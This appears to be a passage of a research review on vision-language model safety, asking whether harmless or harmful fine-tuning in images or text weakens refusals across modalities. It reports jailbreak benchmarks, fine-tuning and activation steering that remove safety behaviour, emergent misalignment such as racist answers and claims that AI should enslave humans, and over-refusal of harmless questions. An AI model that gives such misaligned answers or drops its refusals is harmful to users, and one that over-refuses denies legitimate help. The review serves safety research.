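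Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were also consistently among the most affected, whether the training data was text or images. This suggests that both kinds of training damage refusals in a similar way, since there would be no particular reason to expect the same topics to suffer if image training worked differently.

Vicuna's developers trained a base Llama model on ShareGPT conversations, so Vicuna's refusals probably came from that data. More text of the same kind seems less likely to have weakened them than the image examples. The conversations were probably new to Llama-2-7B-Chat, so they may have contributed more to the losses that Lee and colleagues measured. None of these studies trained one backbone separately on the image part of the mixture, the text part and the whole, which would show how much each part contributes.

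Even so, the results count against a strict version of the view that safety stays with its modality, because Qi and colleagues saw a clear change in text refusals after training with no text-only examples. This loss of refusals would be expected if one mechanism served every modality, but that isn't the only explanation. The training answers are always written text, so a model trained to answer every question about a picture directly may become more likely to begin any reply that way, even if it detects harm in pictures and in sentences by separate means.

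Comparing LLaVA-1.5 with MiniGPT-v2 doesn't really test the third view, that the route into the backbone determines the outcome. The two models have different projectors, but they also differ in backbone, training data and number of weights trained.

### Do refusals taught with images carry over to text?

Safety training offers a test in the opposite direction. Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a set of 2,000 images with about 3,000 instructions and answers, in which unsafe instructions are paired with refusals and explanations. Lee and colleagues mixed VLGuard into the ordinary image training in one run and trained on it afterwards in the other.

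| | Harmful responses, text-only | Harmful responses, with images | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10.4% | – | 68.0% |
| After image training | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| VLGuard mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| VLGuard afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |

The mixed run favours the view that safety training in one modality doesn't carry over to the other, because the model learned to refuse nearly all the harmful image requests but most of the damage to its text refusals remained. When the VLGuard training came afterwards, refusals taught with images also appeared on text-only requests, which favours a shared mechanism.

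That second result is weaker than it looks, because the model may have been refusing almost anything. It refused 73.2% of the harmless questions, and its average score on ordinary image tasks fell from 64.3 to about 42. Most of that drop came from MME, a test with two possible answers per question, where accuracy fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must have largely stopped giving usable answers. A model that rarely gives usable answers produces few harmful responses in any modality, whether or not it recognises harm.

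This over-refusal is mostly new in Vicuna but not in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Llama-2-7B-Chat already refused 68.0% of the harmless questions before it had vision, and the safety training left its refusal rate slightly above that. Vicuna refused only 27.3% before it had vision and 92.8% after the same training.

Zong and colleagues got a better result from the same image safety data, which restored text refusals. After they mixed VLGuard into LLaVA-1.5-7B's training, the model answered 0.19% of the AdvBench requests instead of 6.45%. When the prompts also required the model to agree, the rate fell from 78.3% to 10.6%. The model still answered 82.4% of the harmless XSTest questions, so it had not learned to refuse everything.

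The difficulty of the requests explains part of the disagreement. In Lee and colleagues' mixed run, the rate on SorryBench fell from 26.2% to 15.8%, reversing about half of the increase caused by the image training. On WildJailbreak it fell from 58.1% to 48.6%, reversing about a fifth of the increase. Refusals learned with images seem to carry over fairly well to plain requests but poorly to disguised ones.

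The ordinary examples in the mixture may matter too. If every refusal in the training data comes with an image, and nearly every text-only conversation gets a full answer, a model can reduce its loss by refusing only when an image is present. Training on VLGuard afterwards leaves out those text-only conversations, so refusals can spread to text, including harmless text. In another experiment, Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard alone after its normal training, and it answered only 41.6% of the harmless XSTest questions. Adding 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples raised this to 80.8%, and adding 5,000 text-only Alpaca examples worked equally well. The model trained with the LLaVA examples still answered none of the plain AdvBench requests.

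Lee and colleagues dealt with over-refusal by averaging the weights of two models. One, θ_SL, had received VLGuard after its image training. The other, θ_Chatty, had received more conversations about images instead:

θ = 0.4 · θ_SL + 0.6 · θ_Chatty

The merged model gave harmful responses to 0.3% of text-only requests and 0.7% of image requests, and it scored 61.6 on ordinary image tasks. In the version based on Vicuna, merging cut refusals of harmless questions from 92.8% to 31.1%, close to Vicuna's own 27.3%, while harmful responses stayed around 1% in both modalities. Blanket refusal can't explain those low rates, so safety training on images appears to have improved the handling of harmful text. In a separate run with the Tulu-2 backbone, preference training on image data also cut harmful text-only responses, from 64.7% to 19.5%, but refusals of harmless questions rose from 14.4% to 42.0%.

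Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in the activations when they gave harmful text-only requests to both models, before merging them, and compared each with the starting model. Training on the extra image conversations barely changed the activations. Training on VLGuard changed them much more, with similarity to the starting model falling to nearly 0.7 in the upper layers.

About half of VLGuard's images are harmless, and each of those comes with a harmful written instruction. The model could have learned its text refusals from those instructions alone, so the VLGuard results don't show that learning to refuse harmful images teaches a model to refuse harmful text. Training only on examples where the harm is in the image would settle the question.

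### Models from 2025 and 2026

The backbones in these comparisons date from 2023 or early 2024, and no one seems to have published the same test on a newer vision-language model. *Compositional Unalignment* (November 2026) still relies on Zong and colleagues for the claim that image training weakens inherited safety. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) tests a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, but uses harmful training data.

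Some recent models refuse typed requests reliably. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL answered 5.0% of 200 harmful text-only prompts and the 72B version answered 4.5%. Without the same figures for the Qwen2.5 language models they were built on, we can't tell whether the image training did little damage or later safety training repaired it.

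A model that reliably refuses harmful requests when released may stop doing so after a user fine-tunes it on harmless data. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained only the backbone of Qwen2-VL-7B on 205,000 ordinary image questions and answers. The share of AdvBench requests the model did not refuse rose from 0.38% to 45.38%, but they do not specify whether those requests came with an image.

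## Does training on harmful image data spread to text-only behaviour?

If harmless image data can weaken a model's refusals of text-only requests, harmful image data should be able to weaken them at least as much. But the closest study of harmful image data measured whether a model began to misbehave on ordinary prompts unrelated to its training, not whether its refusals weakened.

Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on harmful examples from one narrow domain leads to broad bad behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. When asked harmless questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. For GPT-4.1,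 the rate was about 50%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice in several domains, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

### Training on portraits with racist answers

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (February 2026), Gulati and Raval looked for emergent misalignment in Gemma 3 4B. They built a dataset of about 1,800 portraits, each paired with a leading question about the person and a racist answer. The portraits came from UTKFace, a public set of more than 20,000 faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, and two large models wrote the questions and answers. One question asks whether a Black teenager is already involved in street crime, and the training answer says that gangs recruited him before he was 12. The harmful content is all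 in the text, since the images are ordinary portraits.

The researchers trained for one pass over 1,500 examples in batches of four, or 375 updates. They added LoRA matrices to every linear layer of the encoder and the language backbone and repeated the training at six ranks from 8 to 256.

Gulati and Raval tested the models on 150 text-only prompts and 250 questions about everyday photographs. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the text prompts, which covered general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. The image questions came from LLaVA's training data. Each model answered every prompt three times, and a judge model, GLM-4.6V, scored the answers from 0 (no misalignment) to 100. They kept the worst of the three scores for each prompt, then averaged these separately for the text and image tests.

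### How much of the damage reached text

The original model scored 1.37 on the image test. After training, the scores depended heavily on the LoRA rank.

| Misalignment score | Text-only prompts | Prompts with an image | Text score ÷ image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA rank 8 | 1.19 ± 0.52 | 39.12 ± 1.51 | 3% |
| LoRA rank 128 | 41.19 ± 2.51 | 70.71 ± 1.22 | 58% |

Gulati and Raval describe the text score at rank 8 as close to the original model's, so training at that rank may not have affected text-only answers at all, but training at rank 128 clearly did. From rank 8 to rank 128, the text score rose by 40 points and the image score by about 32, so the stronger training added more misbehaviour on text than on images. The image score had also nearly stopped rising by rank 128, as doubling the rank to 256 only took it to 71.38.

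Transfer from images to text therefore depends on how strongly the training changed the model, and neither 3% nor 58% is a general figure for Gemma. A rank-128 addition has 16 times as many trainable parameters as a rank-8 addition. Gulati and Raval also kept the scaling factor α/r at 1 by setting α equal to the rank, so the total change to the weights probably grew with the rank.

The change in the ratio doesn't fit either of the simpler views well. The text score reached 41, which shouldn't happen if safety stays with its modality. But the image score rose to 39 while the text score stayed near zero, so text and images don't seem to share everything either.

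A shared change could still produce this pattern. Suppose training pushes the backbone towards hostile answers equally on every prompt, and an answer turns hostile once the push passes some threshold. If the threshold is lower for questions about photographs than for questions about general knowledge, a small push would affect only the image test and a large one would affect both.

The spread of the scores is compatible with thresholds that vary between prompts. If the ± figures are standard errors across prompts, the text scores at rank 128 had a standard deviation of about 31 (2.51 × √150), compared with about 19 for the image scores (1.22 × √250). An average of 41 with a standard deviation of about 31 probably combines many nearly normal answers with many very bad ones.

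One of the scores in the table may also be a mistake. Gulati and Raval report 39.12 ± 1.51 both for rank 8 with entirely harmful data and for a mixture with 10% harmful data, apparently trained at rank 128. Two runs are very unlikely to match to two decimal places in both the average and the error, and the appendix doesn't clarify whether either score is wrong.

If the rank-8 score is the wrong one, the 3% ratio is wrong too. But the image score at rank 8 would have to be about 2 to give the same ratio as at rank 128 (1.19 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 2), and Gulati and Raval state that the image test already detected significant misalignment at rank 8. Transfer was therefore probably weaker at the lower rank, even if the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

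### Other reasons for the gap between text and images

The image test resembled the training data more closely than the text test did, because every training example included a picture. Betley and colleagues found that such resemblance also matters when training and testing both use only text. They trained GPT-4o on number sequences generated by a model they had told to be evil, and the trained model misbehaved most when the test questions had the same structure as the training examples. Their models trained on insecure code also gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer inside a Python template. They also trained models to misbehave only when a trigger, such as a particular word, was present.

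At rank 8, a picture may have worked like such a trigger. Gulati and Raval could have checked this by attaching an unrelated portrait to each of the 150 text prompts. If the text score had risen sharply, the cause would have been the presence of a picture, not the subject of the question.

The two tests also asked about different subjects. Many of the everyday photographs may show people, as the training images did, and a question about a stranger's photograph gives the model an obvious opening for a racist remark, which a general knowledge question usually doesn't. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* counts an answer as emergent misalignment only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the domain of the training data. By that standard, a racist comment about a person in a photograph may not count, because the training taught the model to make such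 comments. The effect did reach other subjects, though. In one example, the model's answers about a picture of a zebra still had a negative slant after an attempted repair, and the judge scored them 25 and 32.

The judge's instructions may also have raised the image scores. They list misrepresenting the picture as a sign of misalignment, which a text-only answer cannot do. When one model described a skydiving scene that had nothing to do with the picture, the judge gave it 95. That answer looks more like a broken model than a malicious one, and the judge gave no separate score for coherence that could tell the two apart. The instructions also told it to choose the higher range when unsure. (*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that the usual test for text models also overestimates the effect.)

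Keeping the worst of three answers makes occasional misbehaviour look more frequent. A prompt that produces a bad answer one time in five has a 49% chance of producing at least one in three attempts (1 − 0.8³). When Gulati and Raval averaged the three answers instead, the image score at rank 128 fell from 70.71 to 55.23. They report that the text score stayed below the image score at every rank and that both still rose with rank.

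Finally, the training changed both the encoder and the backbone. Only changes to the backbone can have raised the text score, but the image score could reflect damage to either part. For example, the encoder may now pass poor representations of images to the backbone. Training only the backbone would make the two scores easier to compare.

Most of these problems would raise the image score relative to the text score. A fairer comparison might therefore show that more than 58% of the effect crossed to text at rank 128.

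### Smaller doses and attempted repairs

Gulati and Raval also trained on mixtures of harmful and benign examples, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% harmful. The image score was 39.12 with 10% harmful data and 70.71 with 100%, so ten times as much harmful data less than doubled the score. If the total stayed at 1,500 examples, the 10% mixture contained about 150 harmful ones. They also report 39.12 for rank 8, so the size of the effect at 10% is uncertain. They report only image scores for the mixtures, so these results don't show whether a small amount of harmful data affects text-only answers.

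To see how the damage was organised inside the model, they collected its activations at the last token for prompts that drew misaligned answers. They used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the activations' size. If σᵢ is the strength of the i-th direction, the share that the top k directions account for is

ρ(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

where r is the total number of directions. Ten directions accounted for 60% to 70% of the total. In the encoder, fewer than five accounted for most of it.

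Gulati and Raval conclude that misalignment occupies a small subspace, but their calculation doesn't isolate misalignment. It uses the fine-tuned model's activations without subtracting those of the original model. Activations in language models tend to concentrate in a few directions anyway, so the original model might give a similar result. The analysis also doesn't compare the directions behind bad text answers with those behind bad image answers, the comparison relevant to transfer.

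They then tried two repairs on the rank-128 model. The first was further training on about 2,000 safe examples from BeaverTails-V, an image-and-text safety dataset, in a domain unrelated to the portraits. This lowered the image score from 70.71 to 40.79. The second left the weights alone and steered the activations. For a set of prompts P, they computed the average change that the harmful training had made at one layer and subtracted a multiple of it:

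c = (1/|P|) Σ [ h_ft(x) − h_base(x) ] over x in P

h′ = h_ft − αc

Here h_ft and h_base are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models, and α is the steering strength, unrelated to LoRA's α.

| Image score, rank 128 | Layer 20 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 70.71 | 70.71 |
| α = 1.1 | 55.34 | 55.32 |
| α = 1.7 | 50.36 | 69.09 |

At α = 1, subtracting c, the average change in activation at that layer, returns the average activation to its original value. A slightly stronger correction removed only about 15 of the 69 points that the harmful training had added. The remaining damage might vary too much between prompts for an average to capture, or the altered weights in later layers might reintroduce it. At layer 25, the strongest steering probably made the answers less coherent, which the judge may have scored as misalignment. Adding c at layer 20 raised the score to 79.17,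 so the average change contributes to the bad behaviour.

Only image scores are available for both repairs. A text score after the BeaverTails-V training would be especially useful, because it would show whether image data, which can damage text-only behaviour, can also repair it. Even a good text score wouldn't show that refusals had recovered, since harmless training can weaken refusals while making ordinary answers more polite.

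### Harmful pictures or harmful answers?

The portraits may have contributed very little to the change in text-only behaviour. Many of the training questions already contain the prejudice, such as one asking whether a woman would make a good AI assistant because she looks obedient. A model could learn to agree with such questions without using the portrait. To find out what the portraits added, researchers would have to train a second copy of Gemma on the same questions and answers without them. If its text score were also about 41, the damage would be better attributed to the text than to the portraits.

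Training on the opposite arrangement, alarming pictures with harmless answers, made models safer. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the abstracts of papers on AI risk to generate 700 threatening images of scenes with dark laboratories, warning signs and surveillance cameras. They wrote 4,200 neutral questions and factual answers about the images, with no refusals or safety labels. They trained four vision-language models on this data at LoRA rank 128, keeping the encoder frozen. The average attack success rate on three sets of image-based attacks fell from 68.7% to 23.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 38.8% to 14.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

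Yang and colleagues think the models learned caution from the threatening scenes, but the training answers could also explain the safety effect. The effect shrank when the researchers used stronger models than GPT-4o-mini to produce the data, and they attribute this to vaguer image descriptions. However, each model wrote both the descriptions and the answers, so the answers changed too. Repeating the training with cheerful pictures and answers in the same style would help separate the two explanations.

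The images were stylised and synthetic, so the result may not extend to real photographs of violence or crime. Still, the result makes it unlikely that grim pictures damage safety simply by appearing in the training data. Together with the portrait experiment, it suggests that the answers in the training data affect safety more than the pictures do.

### The missing test with harmful text requests

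The text score of 41 doesn't measure how often Gemma would refuse a harmful text-only request. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests, while models they had trained to comply with harmful requests answered them but didn't misbehave as broadly elsewhere. Emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals can therefore occur separately.

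The portrait data could plausibly cause both. When a question treats a boy's face as evidence of criminality, a safe model would reject the premise. The training answers accept it, so they train the model to comply with requests it should decline. The model may well refuse other harmful requests less often after this training, but Gulati and Raval didn't measure that.

No 2026 study appears to have trained a vision-language model on harmful image data and then measured its refusals of harmful text-only requests. *Compositional Unalignment*, from November 2026, cites only Gulati and Raval's experiment as an example of fine-tuning that removes a vision-language model's safety training.

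This test matters because refusals depend mostly on what the user types. Li and colleagues found that five of the ten models they tested refused openly harmful typed questions more than 90% of the time, with any picture or none. When a harmful picture was paired with an unrelated harmless question, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time. If training on harmful images made models less likely to refuse harmful text, it would weaken their most dependable safeguard.

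Gulati and Raval said they would release their model weights once their paper was accepted. With those weights, other researchers could give the 520 AdvBench requests, without images, to the original Gemma and to the rank-8 and rank-128 versions, and compare how often each refuses.

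## Does text-only training change how image requests are handled?

No published study appears to have trained a vision-language model on harmful text alone and then measured how often it refuses harmful requests that include an image. Some effect is likely, because text training changes the backbone that every image request passes through, but its size is unknown. Researchers have studied the opposite kind of training much more closely, using text to train models to refuse and then testing them with images.

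### The nearest experiments with harmful training

Researchers could directly test transfer from text to images with existing materials. They could train Gemma on Gulati and Raval's questions and racist answers without the portraits, as suggested above, and then give it the 250 questions about everyday photographs from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. The original Gemma's misalignment score on those questions was close to zero, so even a modest rise would be noticeable.

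*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* also reports emergent misalignment after training on text, in nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, though the effect was much weaker in Gemma. The training data pairs harmless questions on a subject such as medicine with subtly wrong answers (Soligo, 2025). For each model and training run, the misalignment scores come from 400 responses to eight open-ended questions, none of them about pictures. Some Gemma models accept images, so researchers could repeat the training on one of them and add questions about photographs, but this would measure general misbehaviour rather than the loss of refusals.

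People share "uncensored" versions of open vision-language models, but no published comparison seems to isolate how text-only training changed their refusals of image requests. Training on written questions weakened one speech model's refusals of spoken requests and strengthened another's.

*Compositional Unalignment* provides the closest evidence from a vision-language model, although the researchers steered activations and did not train on harmful data. They taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse requests in which an innocent question and an innocent picture are dangerous together, as in the SIUO benchmark. They then computed a direction that weakens refusals of openly harmful typed requests. Steering along this direction also made the model less safe on SIUO, so weakening refusals of harmful typed requests can also weaken refusals of requests whose harm depends on an image.

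The model's replies also became much less coherent, so general damage may explain part of the loss. The typed requests came with a harmless picture, so the experiment didn't use text-only input. The researchers looked for directions that affect the model's preference for refusing over complying. That method favours late steps in producing a refusal, the steps that text and image requests are most likely to share. Fine-tuning on harmful text could change other parts of the process.

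### Unlearning harmful answers from text

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested whether safety training in text alone could protect LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B against harmful image requests. Their method, textual unlearning, pushes a model away from harmful answers as well as towards refusals. They froze the encoder and projector and trained LoRA matrices in the backbone to minimise

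L = −0.5 · ℓ_harm + ℓ_match + ℓ_utility

The first term, ℓ_harm, is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer to a harmful request. It has a minus sign in the loss, so training makes this answer less probable. The second term, ℓ_match, is the negative log-probability of a refusal to the same request, so training makes the refusal more probable. The third, ℓ_utility, measures how much the model's output on ordinary questions differs from the original model's.

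For comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues applied the same method to FigStep, a small set of pictures that show harmful requests as printed text. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, once with FigStep and once with JailBreakV, a larger and more varied collection of attacks with images. They tested the models on new harmful text and on two sets of image attacks.

| Attack success rate, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful text | Jailbreak in Pieces (images) | miniJailBreakV (images) |
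|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% |
| Unlearning, text data | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning, FigStep | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, FigStep | 15.1% | 61.1% | 38.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, JailBreakV | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% |

Training on text sharply reduced successful image attacks, and results were similar for LLaVA-1.6. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that adding image data brings no benefit. Training on image data took 14.7 hours, compared with 2.2 hours for text.

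Chakraborty and colleagues' results are stronger evidence for the transfer from text than for the claim about image data. The text set covered many kinds of harm, whereas FigStep contains only one kind of picture. Ordinary fine-tuning on the more varied JailBreakV data came close to matching textual unlearning, even without the term that pushes the model away from harmful answers. They acknowledge that the range of harms in the data matters more than its modality, but they didn't try unlearning on varied image data.

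*VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied textual unlearning to LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the model began repeating itself and scored zero on two tests of general ability, MME and MM-Vet, so its low rate of harmful answers is poor evidence of safety. Chakraborty and colleagues' own model apparently didn't collapse. Its accuracy on ordinary visual questions was 68.5%, compared with 68.2% before unlearning, and its answers were less repetitive than the original model's. The outcome may therefore depend heavily on the training settings.

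A related method shows a milder form of the same problem. *SGM* (2025) compares two ways of adjusting neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one calibrated on text alone and the other on images with text. With either adjustment, 6% of the replies to 313 image requests were harmful. But the text-only adjustment produced 161 replies shorter than 50 tokens, compared with three for the other. *SGM* attributes the difference to the model stopping too early, though some of the short replies may be refusals.

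### Preference training on text and on images

Lee and colleagues got a much less encouraging result from text-only safety data. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Their model, Tulu-2-VL, had a backbone that had not already been trained on human preferences. They trained one copy on text-only pairs from SafeRLHF and another on pairs with images from SPA-VL.

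| Harmful responses, Tulu-2-VL | Before | After text-only data | After image-text data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only requests, average | 64.7% | 40.9% | 19.5% |
| Requests with images, average | 95.4% | 90.8% | 14.0% |
| FigStep | 94.8% | 87.6% | 21.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 96.0% | 91.7% | 11.0% |
| SIUO | 91.0% | 91.0% | 7.8% |

Text-only training removed 37% of the harmful responses to text requests but only 5% of those to image requests. A 37% reduction for image requests would have lowered their average rate of harmful responses to about 60%. Lee and colleagues therefore concluded that text-only data does not improve safety with images.

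However, a real effect can look small when percentages are close to 100%. On text-only requests, the model gave 1.8 harmful responses for every safe one before the training and 0.7 afterwards. On FigStep, the ratio fell from 18 to 7, almost the same relative change. On MM-SafetyBench, which mixes printed words with generated pictures, it fell from 24 to 11. The training may have pushed the model towards refusal by a similar amount on all these requests, but the model started so far from refusing the image requests that few of its responses changed.

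The SIUO results don't fit this explanation. The same relative change would have reduced harmful responses on SIUO from 91% to about 79%. It has only 167 requests, but chance alone is unlikely to hide a 12-point drop. The text training therefore seems to have helped a little with words printed in images and not at all when the danger came from combining a picture with a question.

Modality doesn't fully explain the advantage of the image-text data. It also reduced harmful responses to text-only requests more than the text-only data did, so it may simply have been a stronger safety treatment. It made the model more reluctant to answer in general, too. The model refused 42.0% of harmless text questions, compared with 18.8% after text-only training, and its accuracy on MME fell from 63.2% to 50.2%.

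### Text leakage and the VLSBench experiments

Hu and colleagues offer an explanation for the good results of text training. In many tests of image safety, the typed question already gives the harm away, so a model can refuse without looking at the picture. They define this leakage with a safety classifier J. If T is the typed question and I the image, an unsafe pair leaks when

J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe

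They applied the definition to four test sets, using a version of Llama Guard that accepts images. In VLSafe, the classifier judged 91.35% of the pairs unsafe with the image and 91.08% unsafe both with and without it. In JailBreakV, the figures were 65.36% and 65.00%, and the gap was also below one point in the other two sets. These numbers alone don't prove leakage, because a classifier that largely ignores images would produce the same result, but the test items support the diagnosis.

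One leaking item pairs a picture of a gambling scene with a request for "a step-by-step guide on how to set up an online gambling site". The request means the same thing without the picture. In an item from VLSBench, the benchmark that Hu and colleagues built to avoid leakage, the picture shows drugs and syringes, and the user asks about the best amount "for fast results with this equipment". The model can identify the equipment only from the picture.

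VLSBench has 2,241 image-question pairs, which Hu and colleagues built in four steps:

1. They had GPT-4o write harmful questions and matching image descriptions from a list of dangerous objects and situations. For existing images, they had Qwen2-VL-72B write the questions.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each question to remove the harmful wording, and the researchers discarded questions that still revealed the harm or had lost their meaning.
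3. An image generator turned the descriptions into pictures, and Qwen2-VL-72B checked that each picture showed what its description said. If it didn't, the model revised the prompt and the generator tried again.
4. GPT-4o filtered out pairs that were harmless or didn't match, and the researchers reviewed the rest.

They then trained models on either text-only or image-text safety data. The table shows the share of safe responses, meaning refusals and answers with a suitable warning. VLSafe pairs openly harmful questions with harmless pictures.

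| Safe responses | VLSafe (leaks) | VLSBench (built not to leak) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, text safety data | 99.6% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, image-text safety data | 96.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 77.5% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text safety data | 99.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, image-text safety data | 99.2% | 78.4% |

Text data worked as well as image data on VLSafe, but less well on VLSBench in both models. A gentler form of textual unlearning, which didn't destroy LLaVA-1.5's general ability, raised its rate of safe responses on VLSBench to only 11.7%. Hu and colleagues conclude that text training is enough for tests whose text reveals what is harmful in the image, while image training is preferable for tests whose text doesn't.

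Text training worked better on Qwen2-VL than this conclusion suggests. Text data alone raised the model's rate of safe responses on VLSBench by 54 points, compared with 65 for image data. Text data achieved about half the gain of image data in LLaVA-1.5-7B and about a third in the 13B version. Text training can therefore change how at least some models handle requests designed to be dangerous only when combined with their image.

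Part of Qwen2-VL's gain may come from hints in the typed questions. One VLSBench question asks how to transport items discreetly, which sounds slightly suspicious even without the picture. When Hu and colleagues removed the images from 200 requests, the original Qwen2-VL's safe responses rose from 16.0% to 29.5%. Some of those replies may only have pointed out the missing picture, but others may have been reactions to the wording. Text training could have made the model more sensitive to such wording.

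The training could also have taught Qwen2-VL to add warnings indiscriminately. Most of the gain came from warnings, which rose from 12.7% to 55.7% of responses, while refusals rose from 1.1% to 11.7%. A similar concern applies to the training method Pragma-VL. According to *Compositional Unalignment*, its harmful examples mostly state the harm in the typed text. Pragma-VL raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's safe responses on SIUO from 26.3% to about 60%, but the model then refused roughly 41% of harmless requests, up from 0.2%. Researchers could test how much of Qwen2-VL's improvement reflects an understanding of the pictures by asking the VLSBench questions with harmless pictures and counting the warnings.

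### How far leakage explains the disagreement

Leakage is a good explanation for some of the difference between Chakraborty and colleagues' results and those of Lee and colleagues. Hu and colleagues found heavy leakage in JailBreakV, which supplied one of Chakraborty and colleagues' two image tests. Lee and colleagues used tests in which the typed words are mostly innocent. Xiao and colleagues classify FigStep and MM-SafetyBench as safe text with an unsafe image, and SIUO as safe text with a safe image.

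Hu and colleagues report that text training brought LLaVA-1.5-7B to 96.4% safe responses on SafeBench, a test that the first version of their paper (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) called FigStep. Lee and colleagues measured a small effect on FigStep, which seems to contradict this result, but the two groups probably tested different versions, since the items Hu and colleagues describe repeat the printed request in the typed question.

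Textual unlearning cut the success rate of Jailbreak in Pieces, the other image test in Chakraborty and colleagues' study, from 75.7% to 7.5%. This drop is harder to explain by leakage because the attack combines a generic typed prompt with a specially optimised image, according to *Compositional Unalignment*. In one example, the typed request also sounded suspicious, but the trained model clearly used the image, because it identified drug equipment there and declined to help for that reason.

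One possible explanation is that the unlearned model refuses vague requests for instructions about "the objects in the image", whatever the objects are. Its unchanged accuracy on ordinary visual questions doesn't rule this out, because those questions ask for short facts, not instructions. Another is that unlearning was stronger than Lee and colleagues' preference training. Measured by counting refusal phrases, unlearning cut the success rate of attacks with new harmful text from 48.4% to 3.6%, whereas the preference training left 40.9% of text attacks successful. A larger change to the backbone may affect responses to image requests even when a smaller one doesn't.

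### Why damage may transfer more easily than safety

Harmful training on text could transfer well to images even if safety training on text transfers poorly. Safety examples in text can teach a model to refuse when it recognises danger, but they give it no practice at recognising danger in pictures. Harmful training doesn't depend on that skill, because it can remove refusals just by weakening the link between recognising danger and refusing.

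Suppose a model recognises 95% of harmful typed requests and 30% of harmful pictures, and refuses 70% of whatever it recognises.

| Share of harmful requests refused | Typed requests | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (70% of recognised harm refused) | 66.5% | 21% |
| After safety training in text (100%) | 95% | 30% |
| After harmful training in text (10%) | 9.5% | 3% |

In this invented example, safety training raises the refusal rate by 28.5 points for typed requests but only 9 for pictures, and harmful training removes six-sevenths of the refusals for both. Real models may not separate the two steps so neatly, but Lee and colleagues' result on SIUO doesn't imply that damage from harmful text would also be limited to text.

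Xiao and colleagues found some evidence that the recognition step is weaker for pictures. They measured attention in Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B at the layers most closely involved in refusals. When the models refused harmful text, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention given to text. When the models failed to refuse requests with a dangerous image, the dangerous parts received 3.0% of the attention given to the image. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because an image usually contributes many more tokens than a typed question.

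### A suitable test for harmful text training

The choice of test matters as much for harmful training as for safety training. Suppose researchers trained a model on harmful text and its share of harmful answers on VLSafe rose from 5% to 80%. That would show only that the model had stopped refusing harmful typed questions, with or without a picture.

The decisive test needs requests whose text is harmful only in combination with the accompanying images. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a way to construct such requests from harmful sentences that mention two concrete objects, by showing the objects in pictures instead of naming them. Researchers could train a model on some harmful intents in written form, then test it on different intents, both as full sentences and as questions with pictures.

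Researchers would also need a second copy of the model, trained on harmless text, because ordinary text training can weaken refusals too. They should check that both copies still understand the pictures, since a model may stop refusing simply because it no longer recognises a syringe. Harmful answers that correctly use details from the picture would rule out that explanation.

### Do models have image-grounded safety to lose?

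Many models rarely respond safely to requests whose harm depends on the image, even before harmful fine-tuning. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the original LLaVA-1.5-7B responded safely to 6.6% of VLSBench, and all of those safe responses were warnings. Harmful training couldn't lower its refusal rate because it was already zero.

Newer models start with more safe behaviour that fine-tuning could remove, but how much depends on the test. Xiao and colleagues tested four models before applying any defence. One of their benchmarks, HoliSafe, has a subset of innocent questions about unsafe images.

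| Unsafe responses | VLSBench | SIUO | HoliSafe, safe text and unsafe image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.1% | 46.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69.4% | 68.9% | 96.7% |
| InternVL2-8B | 76.4% | 61.7% | 92.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 89.2% | 70.1% | 99.8% |

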